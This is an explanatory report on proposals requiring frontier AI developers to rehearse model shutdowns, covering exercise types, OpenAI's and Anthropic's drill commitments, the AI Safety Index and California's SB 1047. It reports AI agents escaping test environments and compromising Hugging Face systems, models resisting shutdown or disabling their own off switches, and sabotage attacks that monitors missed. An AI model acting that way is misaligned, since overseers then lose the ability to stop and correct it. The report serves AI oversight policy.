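# Proposals to Require Rehearsed Shutdown and Emergency-Response Exercises at Frontier AI Developers

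## What a shutdown exercise is and why one would be required

A shutdown exercise is a planned event in which an AI company's staff practise stopping one of its models. They may just talk through the steps, or they may carry out the real procedures, up to switching off a system that customers are using. Proposals for such exercises concern frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law defines this group by its own threshold of computing power, cost or revenue.

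Most of the proposals are meant to address a loss of control, a term whose definition varies. In a report for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues use it for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences (*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, 2025). Smaller failures of containment have already happened. In July 2026, Roll Call reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment the week before (*AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). By November, the Governor of California was citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting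 even stronger*, 2026).

### What there is to stop

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. A model can run on many machines, so stopping it means stopping every process that uses its weights. A frontier developer normally has several kinds of these processes running at once.

One process a developer might need to shut down is a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust a model's weights over weeks or months. Engineers can end the job, but this does not delete the model, because the software regularly saves checkpoints, stored states from which training can resume. Someone also has to make sure that nothing restarts the run. Hardware fails often in clusters of this size, so developers automate recovery, which helps in normal operation but could undo an emergency shutdown.

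Developers also deploy models internally, for use within the company, whether or not the public ever gets access. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a loss-of-control scenario in which a developer under competitive pressure uses a new system for AI research, and the resulting systems become able to copy themselves and resist shutdown. Closing the public website would not stop those systems. The California Legislature's digest of SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, also refers to developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

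In the public service, the developer runs the trained model to produce outputs, a process called inference, for customers who reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can suspend one account, cut off all users, or stop inference altogether. In June 2026, US Commerce Department export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, Roll Call reported. Blocking users does not by itself stop the machines behind the service, which could keep running the model for the company's own staff.

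Cloud companies also run copies of some models in their data centres and sell access to their own customers. A developer may need a cloud company's engineers to stop those copies, perhaps at night and under a contract that nobody has checked for shutdown terms.

Once a model's weights are published or stolen, other people can run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot shut those copies down. Wasil and colleagues warn that a leak or theft could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 accounted for this limit by applying "full shutdown" only to the copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. An exercise can cover a company's response to a leak, such as whom to warn and how to look for copies, but not the shutdown of copies the company does not control.

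### From capability to witnessed rehearsal

Rules about shutdown differ a good deal in how much proof they demand. It helps to think of a ladder with four steps.

The least demanding proposals require only that a developer have a shutdown capability, meaning the technical and organisational means to stop a model, whether or not anyone has tried them. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would oblige large AI companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop inference, end user access, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. The bill does not require companies to test this capability. The Department of Homeland Security would verify a shutdown only after ordering one, so the first official check of the mechanism could come during a real emergency.

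A demonstration requirement is stricter, because the developer must show at least once, with evidence, that the capability works. California's plan of November 2026 seems to belong in this category. The Governor of California describes it as requiring companies to develop "verified" protocols for shutting down their models. Whether that amounts to demonstration depends on what "verified" means, which is unclear from the governor's summary. A verifier might watch a model stop, or might only read the procedure and find it sensible.

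A shutdown or emergency response that works in a demonstration may not work later, because developers change their software constantly and staff leave. Scheduled rehearsals address this by having the developer practise the procedure repeatedly. Somani and colleagues, for example, recommend that AI developers set up clear escalation protocols and "conduct regular training exercises to ensure their effectiveness", though this is not yet a rule.

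The most demanding kind of rehearsal takes place before a witness, a person or body from outside the team being tested who observes the exercise and reports on it. Without a witness, a regulator has only the company's word that the drill took place and went well. Existing proposals tend to include parts of this requirement without combining them. According to the California Legislature's digest, SB 1047 would have required developers to retain a third-party auditor every year. That provides an outsider and a schedule, but the auditor's task was to audit compliance, which can mean reviewing documents. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular emergency drills and, separately, auditors stationed inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. A drill observed by one of these auditors would be a witnessed rehearsal, but their list does not connect the two recommendations.

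### Why rehearse

The general argument for rehearsing a shutdown applies to any emergency procedure, not just those for AI. People seldom use these procedures, so faults stay hidden until someone needs them. Customers will report a broken login page within minutes, but nobody notices a broken shutdown script. The engineer who wrote it may move to another team, and the service it was meant to stop may migrate to a new cluster, while the written plan still looks complete. Representative Ted Lieu, the Kill Switch Act's sponsor, wrote in an article defending the bill, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." I think that is as good a reason to test a procedure as to have one, but the bill does not require testing.

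Rehearsal can establish less about AI emergencies than about fires or floods, because an AI system may work against the people trying to stop it. The emergencies covered by the AI Kill Switch Act include a system that interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction or hides its actions from a shutdown mechanism. A drill on a well-behaved model tests the staff, their permissions and the technical systems, but it gives little evidence about a model that resists. Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Still, a drill would at least reveal if a company cannot stop a cooperative model under calm conditions, and such a company would be unlikely to stop a resisting one.

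### Tabletop, functional and live exercises

The United States already has a standard vocabulary for this kind of practice. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020), the exercise doctrine of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives flexible guidance to any organisation that wants to prepare for emergencies. It divides exercises into discussion-based ones and operations-based ones, in which people respond in real time.

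Suppose that an order reaches a developer at three in the morning on a Sunday: stop one model everywhere.

In a tabletop exercise, the responsible people talk through that scenario without touching any systems. A facilitator presents events and problems to the group. FEMA wants participants to be reminded that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment", so that they will admit what they do not know. The exercise mostly reveals faults involving people and authority. For example, nobody may have the phone number of the cloud partner's night desk, or two executives may each believe that the other gives the shutdown order. A tabletop is also an inexpensive way to find out whether a company knows when to act. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and without one, a company's managers may disagree about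 when to stop the model.

In a functional exercise, staff carry out the real procedures under time pressure, but some actions are simulated. In FEMA's version, controllers introduce events from a prepared script, and a "simulation cell" plays the organisations that are not taking part. Evaluators compare what people do with what the plan prescribes. At an AI developer, the duty engineer would log in, wake the right colleagues and prepare the shutdown command, but send it to a test copy. She might know exactly what to do but discover during the exercise that her account lacks permission to stop jobs on another team's cluster.

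A live exercise stops a real training run or a real service. HSEEP does not use the term, but its nearest equivalents are the drill, which validates a single function within one organisation, and the full-scale exercise, which usually involves several organisations and the real movement of resources. Stopping one internal service would be a drill, while stopping a model at the developer and at two cloud partners on the same night would be close to a full-scale exercise. Only a live exercise can reliably show that a process keeps running after everyone believes it has ended, for example because an automatic scheduler restarted it or a research team had a copy that was missing from the inventory. It can also show what else breaks. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the government to weigh the risk that a shutdown measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and to consider moving dependent operations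 to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. It is hard to find out whether such a move works by only discussing it. Live exercises are the most expensive kind because real work stops.

FEMA advises running a programme of exercises that share a set of priorities and grow more complex over time, though they need not progress strictly from discussions to full-scale exercises. It would make sense for a developer to discuss who is allowed to shut down a live service before doing so in an exercise.

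An exercise can prove something only if there is a standard to meet. FEMA's "capability targets" combine a critical task, the size of the job and a time limit. Its sample target for chemical spills is to assess, contain and begin to clean up releases from a set number of sites within a set time of an incident. An AI equivalent might be "within 30 minutes of the order, stop inference of the named model at all sites that run it". The 30-minute figure is only an illustration, but without some figure, evaluators can report little more than whether the staff seemed competent.

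After the exercise, an after-action report gives an overview, analyses performance against each objective and lists corrective actions. The accompanying improvement plan assigns each action an owner and a deadline, and FEMA wants organisations to track the actions until they are complete. The missing phone number should therefore have been added by the next exercise. If it hasn't, the earlier report shows how long the company has known about the problem.

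In this process, the evaluation team drafts the report, but senior leaders of the participating organisations, or people they designate, review and confirm its findings. That suits an organisation that wants to learn, but it fits regulation badly. A regulator who wants proof would probably not let the company being tested approve the findings, and the no-fault discussion might become less frank if a licence or a fine depended on it.

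### The stop and the wider response

Stopping the model is one part of handling an emergency. First, someone has to notice that something is wrong and tell a person with authority. During or after the shutdown, the company has to inform the government, its customers and the public. Somani and colleagues divide the work into detection, escalation and containment. Chinese law divides it into four phases, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists as prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The shutdown falls within the response phase.

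The wider response also has legal deadlines. According to Zhang and colleagues, California's SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days for an incident report. After a shutdown order, it would also require the company to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the system did), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to the government that it had complied.

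A developer can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other. Its engineers might stop a model within minutes but wipe the logs that investigators need. Or its executives might hold an excellent tabletop exercise on whom to call and what to tell the press, even though the shutdown command no longer works. So a proposal for "emergency exercises" or "drills" would not necessarily require anyone to stop a model, and many of the calls for exercises are mainly about the wider response.

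The proposals differ in what a developer must be able to shut down, which may be only the public service or may also include training runs, internal deployment and the copies at cloud partners. They also differ in whether the developer must demonstrate a shutdown or only have the means to perform one, how often it must rehearse, and who observes.

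## Drills the developers promised in their own safety frameworks

Some of the earliest promises to rehearse an AI emergency came from developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each made one in a frontier safety policy, a document that sets out how a company will test its models for severe risks and respond to those it finds. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Companies began writing these policies voluntarily and can revise them. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, so a promise in it to hold drills would now have some legal force.

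### OpenAI's yearly safety drills

OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that its Safety Advisory Group "will call for safety drills at a recommended minimum yearly basis". The group's members come from across the company and advise its leadership on catastrophic risks. OpenAI wanted the drills to prepare it for fast-moving emergencies by working out default responses to foreseeable scenarios and building "muscle memory" for them. It also wanted to find out whether those responses would hold up under the pressures of its own business and culture.

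OpenAI's commitment only recommended that drills be held yearly. The advisory group could call for a drill, but the chief executive or a delegate made the final decision, which the board could overrule. OpenAI did not specify what a drill had to include, and the clause did not require anyone to stop a model. Third-party auditors were to check the company's risk evaluations but had no role in the drills.

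OpenAI may also have had fairly slow emergencies in mind. Its worked example of a "fast-track" decision starts with a forecast that a model will reach a critical level of hacking ability within six months. That would give the company time to hold meetings, which it would not have if a model were already copying itself to other machines.

OpenAI dropped the promise after sixteen months. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no drill clause, and the tenth item in its change log begins "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI said it was shifting to a "more durable approach" of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards to find weaknesses, and of assessing how well the safeguards work. Neither version mentions a drill that had taken place.

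This reasoning has some merit, because OpenAI was releasing models more often than before, and a yearly drill can miss a fault introduced by a later release. But red-teaming is a poor substitute for a drill, because it tests whether someone can beat a safeguard, while a drill tests what staff do after that happens. Even daily red-teaming might not reveal that the engineer on call does not know who may order a shutdown.

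The 2025 framework comes closest to a drill in a table of sample tests, where OpenAI suggests studying whether people with the right expertise understand alerts from a monitoring system and act on them before significant harm occurs. It offers these tests as examples and does not commit to running them. For its more dangerous models, OpenAI also requires round-the-clock on-call staff and procedures for undoing changes to its systems, but it sets no schedule for practising either.

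OpenAI has since written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework defines loss of control partly as the inability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". It describes an incident response plan that covers detection, investigation, containment and reporting to authorities, and says OpenAI may hold a retrospective after an incident if needed. It does not promise that OpenAI will rehearse the plan or test a shutdown. OpenAI uses the document to comply with SB 53, so California has no drill promise in it to enforce.

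The Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework again, after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for hacking ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still judged the model by the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 update, which had dropped the drills.

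In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the end of September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error). The company was working on a framework to codify such practices, and that framework could yet lead to a new commitment to drills. The record of a successful shutdown test would fit easily into this documentation.

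### What OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's practical ability to stop models improved a good deal in 2026, though its written policy stayed the same. It improved because of an incident that summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused research workloads afterwards. Such a pause can teach engineers some of what a live exercise would, but only after the damage has happened.

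OpenAI then changed how its staff respond to alerts. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the new procedure, in which an AI monitor reads the reasoning of OpenAI's agents and alerts staff when one seems to be doing something dangerous. The responders must pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The 2023 drills were supposed to produce this sort of default response. OpenAI told Axios that the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, though catching a known incident in hindsight is easier than catching a new one.

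OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system the company has built to stop its models. The system tracks every research workload in which a model produces output, including during training and evaluation, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room itself fails, model output also stops, which is a sensible design because a fault then causes a shutdown instead of preventing one. OpenAI describes Control Room as covering its research infrastructure, which is only part of what a full shutdown would have to reach.

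The 35 seconds start only once somebody has decided to intervene. Before that, responders may have spent up to half an hour working out whether the alert was real, so the human part of the process can take about fifty times as long as the technical part. The human part also depends most on practice. Responders may hesitate to interrupt a colleague's expensive experiment at night, and faster software will not change that. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove that hesitation in the most severe cases. Exercises would then have to test whether the software stops the right things, and whether staff can safely restart what it stopped by mistake.

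### Anthropic's exercises

Anthropic's promise was more specific than OpenAI's. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the company promised to develop procedures for incident scenarios, including pausing a training run and restricting access to a model already in use, and to run exercises to practice for them. OpenAI's clause did not link either action to exercises.

By December 2025 Anthropic's policy had reached version 2.2, and METR counted the company among those with stated conditions for halting both development and deployment. Version 3.0, released in 2026, weakened those conditions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, assesses AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists reversing the "walk-back on pause commitments" first among its recommendations for Anthropic. The Index's executive summary does not mention the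 exercises, so it does not show whether Anthropic kept, reworded or dropped its promise to run them.

Weaker pause conditions make a pause exercise harder to design. If the duty to stop depends partly on what competitors are doing, as it now does at some companies, participants may spend the exercise arguing about whether to pause. Discovering that disagreement might be useful, but the engineers would get no practice at pausing.

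Anthropic has published more about detecting sabotage than about shutting systems down. Axios reported that the company concentrates on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage, rather than on automatic shutdown. In one set of tests, researchers designed 40 simulated attacks and ran the monitoring ten times. It caught only eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. METR, an outside organization, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed. These tests are a kind of rehearsal, but they cover only detection, which must succeed before anyone would order a shutdown.

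### The other developers

Drills are not a normal part of frontier safety policies. METR identified nine elements that recur across the twelve policies, among them capability thresholds, security for model weights, and accountability, but neither emergency drills nor shutdown tests are on the list. The practice had therefore not spread through the industry by the end of 2025, though an individual company's policy could still contain a clause on it.

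Conditions for stopping are much more common. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all state when they would halt a model's deployment and when they would halt its development. For Amazon and xAI, METR lists only conditions for halting deployment. Meta says that if a model reaches the company's critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development".

Most of these are rules about planned decisions. A company evaluates a model, finds a dangerous capability and chooses not to release it or not to train it further. The company can take a week to decide, and nobody has to find a rogue process at night or phone a cloud partner. A developer could therefore follow its halting rule perfectly for years without knowing how quickly it could stop a model that was already running.

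### Exercises that companies have actually held

There is public evidence of several exercises involving frontier developers, but none of it describes a company practising the shutdown of its own model.

The US government hosted two of these exercises. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between the federal cybersecurity agency and industry, held a four-hour tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts took part, including officials from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. The agency did not disclose the scenario, but an official said it explored current threats and how government and companies can share information about them.

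The Army held its second AI tabletop exercise in April 2026, with leaders from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several cybersecurity firms. The Army wanted advice on where to invest in automated cyber defences, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The developers attended as experts on defending someone else's networks. That experience may help them in an emergency of their own, mainly by showing them whom to call in government.

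The companies' private practices are harder to establish. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were planning for the public and political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. They considered a large cyberattack the most likely case, perhaps one that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

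This planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can shape the laws that follow a disaster. The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI. Companies have good reasons to prepare for that response, but none of this planning involves rehearsing the technical shutdown, even though one of the possible triggers Curi describes is a swarm of agents escaping from a test environment.

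An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". This suggests that OpenAI kept running some form of drill, or resumed it, after removing the promise from its framework. These are probably tabletop exercises, since teams "discuss" the scenarios. The spokesperson did not say whether any scenario included a shutdown, how often the exercises take place or what they have revealed. Anthropic declined to comment.

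### What the AI Safety Index records

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed. Seven independent experts graded each domain from A to F, and the institute averaged their scores. The evidence predates OpenAI's 30-minute rule and Control Room.

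None of the 37 indicators is named for emergency preparedness or drills. These topics fall under broader indicators, such as risk treatment, serious incident reporting, and internal monitoring and control. The table gives each company's grades and the finding or recommendation in the executive summary most relevant to stopping a model.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks grade | Finding or recommendation closest to an emergency stop |
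|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Should reverse the weakening of its pause commitments |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Should end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of the executives |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Has provisions on loss of control; should set up audits of its framework |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Has some meaningful incident-response infrastructure, but no published framework |
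| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No published framework |
| xAI | F | D | No procedure connects a breached threshold to a deployment decision |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No published framework |
| Mistral | F | F | Should publish a full framework |

These findings mostly concern authority. If it is unclear who at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, a shutdown could stall while people look for someone to approve it, however good the software is. The entry for Z.ai, a Chinese developer, is a reminder that a company may have working emergency arrangements without a published policy. A company may also publish a policy it could not carry out, so the grades are weak evidence of how any of the nine companies would perform in an emergency.

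One statement in a July 2025 company survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) described a company that could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had successfully tested a full rollback, including internal deployments, in the past 12 months. Another described the same kind of recent test for restricting particular capabilities, such as web browsing.

The rollback statement is close to a specification for a yearly live exercise. It has a time limit and an expiry date, and it covers the company's own use of the model as well as its customers' use. Such an exercise would not show that the company can stop a training run or manage with no model running, because a rollback replaces the new model with an older one. The survey also relied on companies' self-descriptions. Even so, the statement is more precise than anything OpenAI wrote about drills in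 its frameworks.

### Whether to leave drills to the developers

Developers have a reasonable case for designing and running their own exercises. Their engineers know which jobs run where, which of them restart automatically and what would break if they stopped. Developers can also change a plan quickly. OpenAI brought in a new alert procedure and a new shutdown system within months of the Hugging Face breach. If a legislature had written a detailed drill requirement at the start of 2026, staff might now be practising a manual procedure that Control Room has already replaced.

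This argument supports letting developers write the script for an exercise, but it is a much weaker case for letting them decide whether to hold one. OpenAI ended its commitment to yearly drills with one line in a change log, without needing outside permission. It had proposed the drills partly as a test against business pressure, which is also a reason to skip them. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped the drills for that reason, but a company could do so and give a respectable explanation instead.

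Developers have backed away from other safety promises too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approached their red lines, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". OpenAI did not replace its drills with anything much firmer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, welcomed the 2025 version's attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that its sections on safeguards do not state how much assurance OpenAI must have. The reviewer concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

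Even when a company keeps its promise, outsiders must rely on its own account of how an exercise went. This could change at OpenAI. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began admitting outside assessors in November 2026 to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They would be well placed to watch a shutdown drill if OpenAI held one and invited them.

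## California's SB 1047 and its full-shutdown clause

In 2024 California's legislators tried to make the ability to stop a model a legal duty for developers. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in February. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Its shutdown clause is still worth reading closely because the drafters had to define what "stopping a model" means in law, and they changed their definition as they revised the bill.

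### What had to be stoppable

The bill applied only to "covered models". Until 2027, a model would count if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would set the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

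These thresholds were high for the time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 2024 hearing, put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the main computing threshold, so legislators were writing shutdown rules for models that nobody had built yet.

Under SB 1047, a full shutdown meant ending the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and "covered model derivatives" the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. The definition applied regardless of who was using the model, so a developer that cut off its customers but kept the model running for its own researchers would not have carried out a full shutdown.

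The bill did not define "controlled," so the clause's scope is less clear in some cases. If a cloud partner hosts a copy of the model, for example, the developer may have a contractual right to end the arrangement but no technical means of stopping the machines. A court would have had to decide whether that amounts to control.

Read literally, the definition of a derivative also excluded copies fine-tuned with at most 3 × 10^25 operations unless the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This was probably a drafting error, since the June version had no such cost condition, and a court might have treated an excluded copy as the covered model itself. Before listing what to shut down, though, a developer would have had to decide whether to include these copies.

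A full shutdown did not require the developer to delete the model's weights or checkpoints. The bill also did not specify how long the model had to stay off or who could approve a restart.

### The duties around the shutdown

The developer would have had to implement "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train the model. This early deadline would have prevented companies from leaving the shutdown mechanism until just before release. However, before training, a developer could show only that it was able to stop a training job, not that it could shut down a public service that would not exist for months. By release, the model would be running on different machines under different teams, so a mechanism that satisfied the bill on the first day of training might later have reached only part of what a full shutdown covered.

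The bill set no time limit for "promptly." The 35 seconds that OpenAI gives for its Control Room system would surely count as prompt, but a company's lawyers could have argued that several hours also did, or longer in a complicated case.

The bill also required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It defined critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. Neither the February nor the June text contained this duty, so legislators added it late. The concern is sensible because a hospital or a power company might come to depend on a model. But the duty applied at the moment of shutdown, when there is little time to find out who depends on the model. A developer that sells access through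 a programming interface may not know what its customers have built, let alone what their customers have built. To weigh the risk properly, it would need a list of critical users in advance. The bill did not require one, though a tabletop exercise would have been an easy way to discover that it was missing.

Finally, each developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and implement it as written. The protocol had to describe in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". The February version of the bill had instead called for the conditions that "would require" one. The earlier wording suggests a binding trigger, while the later wording is closer to a company's forecast of its own behaviour.

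Even so, the clause had some force. The bill required the protocol to be specific enough for a third party to tell readily whether the company had followed it, and it made senior staff responsible for compliance. A company whose protocol said it would stop a model caught copying its own weights would have broken the law by letting such a model run. SB 1047 would have made each large developer write down the kind of threshold that Somani and colleagues later found missing, though each developer would still have chosen its own.

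### How the definition narrowed

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The original version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined full shutdown much more broadly, as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers and storage devices in the custody, control or possession of "a person". It expressly included machines that someone else provided remotely by agreement, which would have settled much of the later uncertainty about cloud companies. But because "a person" could be anyone, on a broad reading a developer that had published its weights would have needed a way to stop the copies on strangers' computers.

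The definition had not narrowed by the spring. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), written for a hearing on 2 April, described the duty as a "kill switch" that had to work on all copies and derivative models, on all computers and storage devices.

By early June the drafters had limited the shutdown duty to computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator. They had also excluded models available under a licence that nobody had negotiated individually, as open models usually are. The California Chamber of Commerce, in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the exclusions hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". It argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into the models themselves and might be liable for later uses they could not control, which would make it harder for them to release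 open models.

The technical part of this objection is strong, because a developer cannot shut down published copies on other people's machines. The developer could include a remote off switch in the accompanying software, but users could remove it. A duty to stop every copy would in practice have banned developers from publishing the weights of covered models, and legislators could have debated such a ban openly if they had wanted one.

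The committee responded by amending the definition to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control and to let the developer build the shutdown into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of into the model. In its analysis, the committee assured open-source users that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The June wording was still loose, because it defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of the listed items and applied the condition of developer control only to derivatives. The August text changed "any" to "all" and applied the condition to covered models too. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August bill that seems to come from its supporters, explains that, as a result, once a developer has released a model's weights, other people's copies fall outside the shutdown requirement.

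The drafters narrowed the clause in this respect but widened it in another. Under the February version, a developer could avoid the duty by making a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or was close to having, a hazardous capability. A company whose own tests found its model safe could therefore have gone without an off switch, even though it would need one if those tests were wrong. The June amendments removed the exemption, which had by then been renamed, and added training runs to the definition of full shutdown.

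| | Introduced, February 2024 | Committee amendments, June 2024 | Passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies to stop | All copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person", including remote ones | The covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | The covered model and derivatives, if the developer controls them |
| Training runs named in the definition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption for models judged safe | Yes | No | No |
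| Duty to weigh disruption to critical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |
| Review of safeguards | Periodic | Annual | Annual |
| Third-party audit | "As appropriate" | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Annual, from 2026 |
| Test or rehearsal of the shutdown | None | None | None |

Narrowing the definition of full shutdown to copies the developer controls was the right decision, because a developer can't shut down other copies or rehearse doing so. But a developer that published its weights would have had the least to shut down, even though its model would be the hardest to stop. Once weights are published, the developer can no longer enforce decisions about them. The bill addressed this risk before release by prohibiting developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling mass casualties or comparable harm.

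### A second switch at the data centre

SB 1047 also imposed a shutdown duty on companies that rent out large computing clusters. A cluster counted if its network ran at more than 100 gigabits per second and its machines could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, reaching the 10^26-operation threshold would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, though real training runs are slower because chips rarely reach their theoretical maximum.

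Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and keep records for seven years. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". The February version of the bill had instead required the capability to enact a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". The final version removed the emergency condition and specified more exactly what the operator had to be able to shut down.

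This second switch would have been valuable because it did not depend on the developer. If a model had taken over the developer's administrator accounts, or if executives refused to stop a profitable system, the cloud company could still have cut off the machines. It would not have needed to know which processes belonged to the dangerous model, since it could stop everything the customer was running, though doing so could also destroy work unrelated to the emergency.

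The arrangement had weaknesses. If a developer trained in its own data centres, no second company could have shut down its models. The annual audit covered only developers' duties, so no outsider had to check the cloud company's shutdown mechanism, although the Attorney General could request records. Fines for operators were capped at $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for related violations. The bill also did not specify who should decide to cut off a customer, and did not require the operator and the developer to practise together, so either company might have waited for the other to act.

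### Whether anyone had to test it

The bill did not require developers to test or rehearse a shutdown as introduced, in its June text, or in the version that passed. Its many testing provisions concerned how dangerous the model was. Developers had to keep enough detail about those tests for outsiders to replicate them.

The bill's closest provision to a rehearsal requirement was a duty to re-evaluate, every year, the "procedures, policies, protections, capabilities, and safeguards" that the developer had put in place, presumably including the shutdown capability. A careful company might have done this by stopping a real service, but holding a meeting might also have met the duty.

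The February version had a more demanding purpose for this review, which was to make sure that "the covered model or its users cannot remove or bypass" the safeguards. The developer would have had to check whether a model could disable its own off switch, which is harder than checking whether an engineer can operate one. The final text required the review once a year but left out that purpose.

The bill's final text would have required yearly audits by an outside auditor, starting in January 2026. The auditor would have had to assess the steps the company had taken to comply, identify any violations, and judge its internal controls, including whether senior staff had real power to ensure compliance. When the bill was in hearings in April, the Future of Life Institute had urged legislators to require independent audits, arguing that large companies "should not be grading their own homework",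 and the Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested that audits might be critical.

Under SB 1047, an auditor could have checked whether a written shutdown procedure existed, who was responsible for it and whether that person had the authority to use it. The auditor could also have asked for a demonstration, and a cautious audit firm might have insisted on one before signing its report. But the bill entitled auditors to unredacted "materials", which suggests documents more than live systems, so a developer that refused a demonstration would not clearly have broken any rule.

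State officials could have closed this gap later. Under the bill, the Government Operations Agency had to issue binding audit rules by January 2027, and those rules might have required auditors to watch a shutdown. But the first audits would have taken place a year earlier, guided only by "best practices for auditors."

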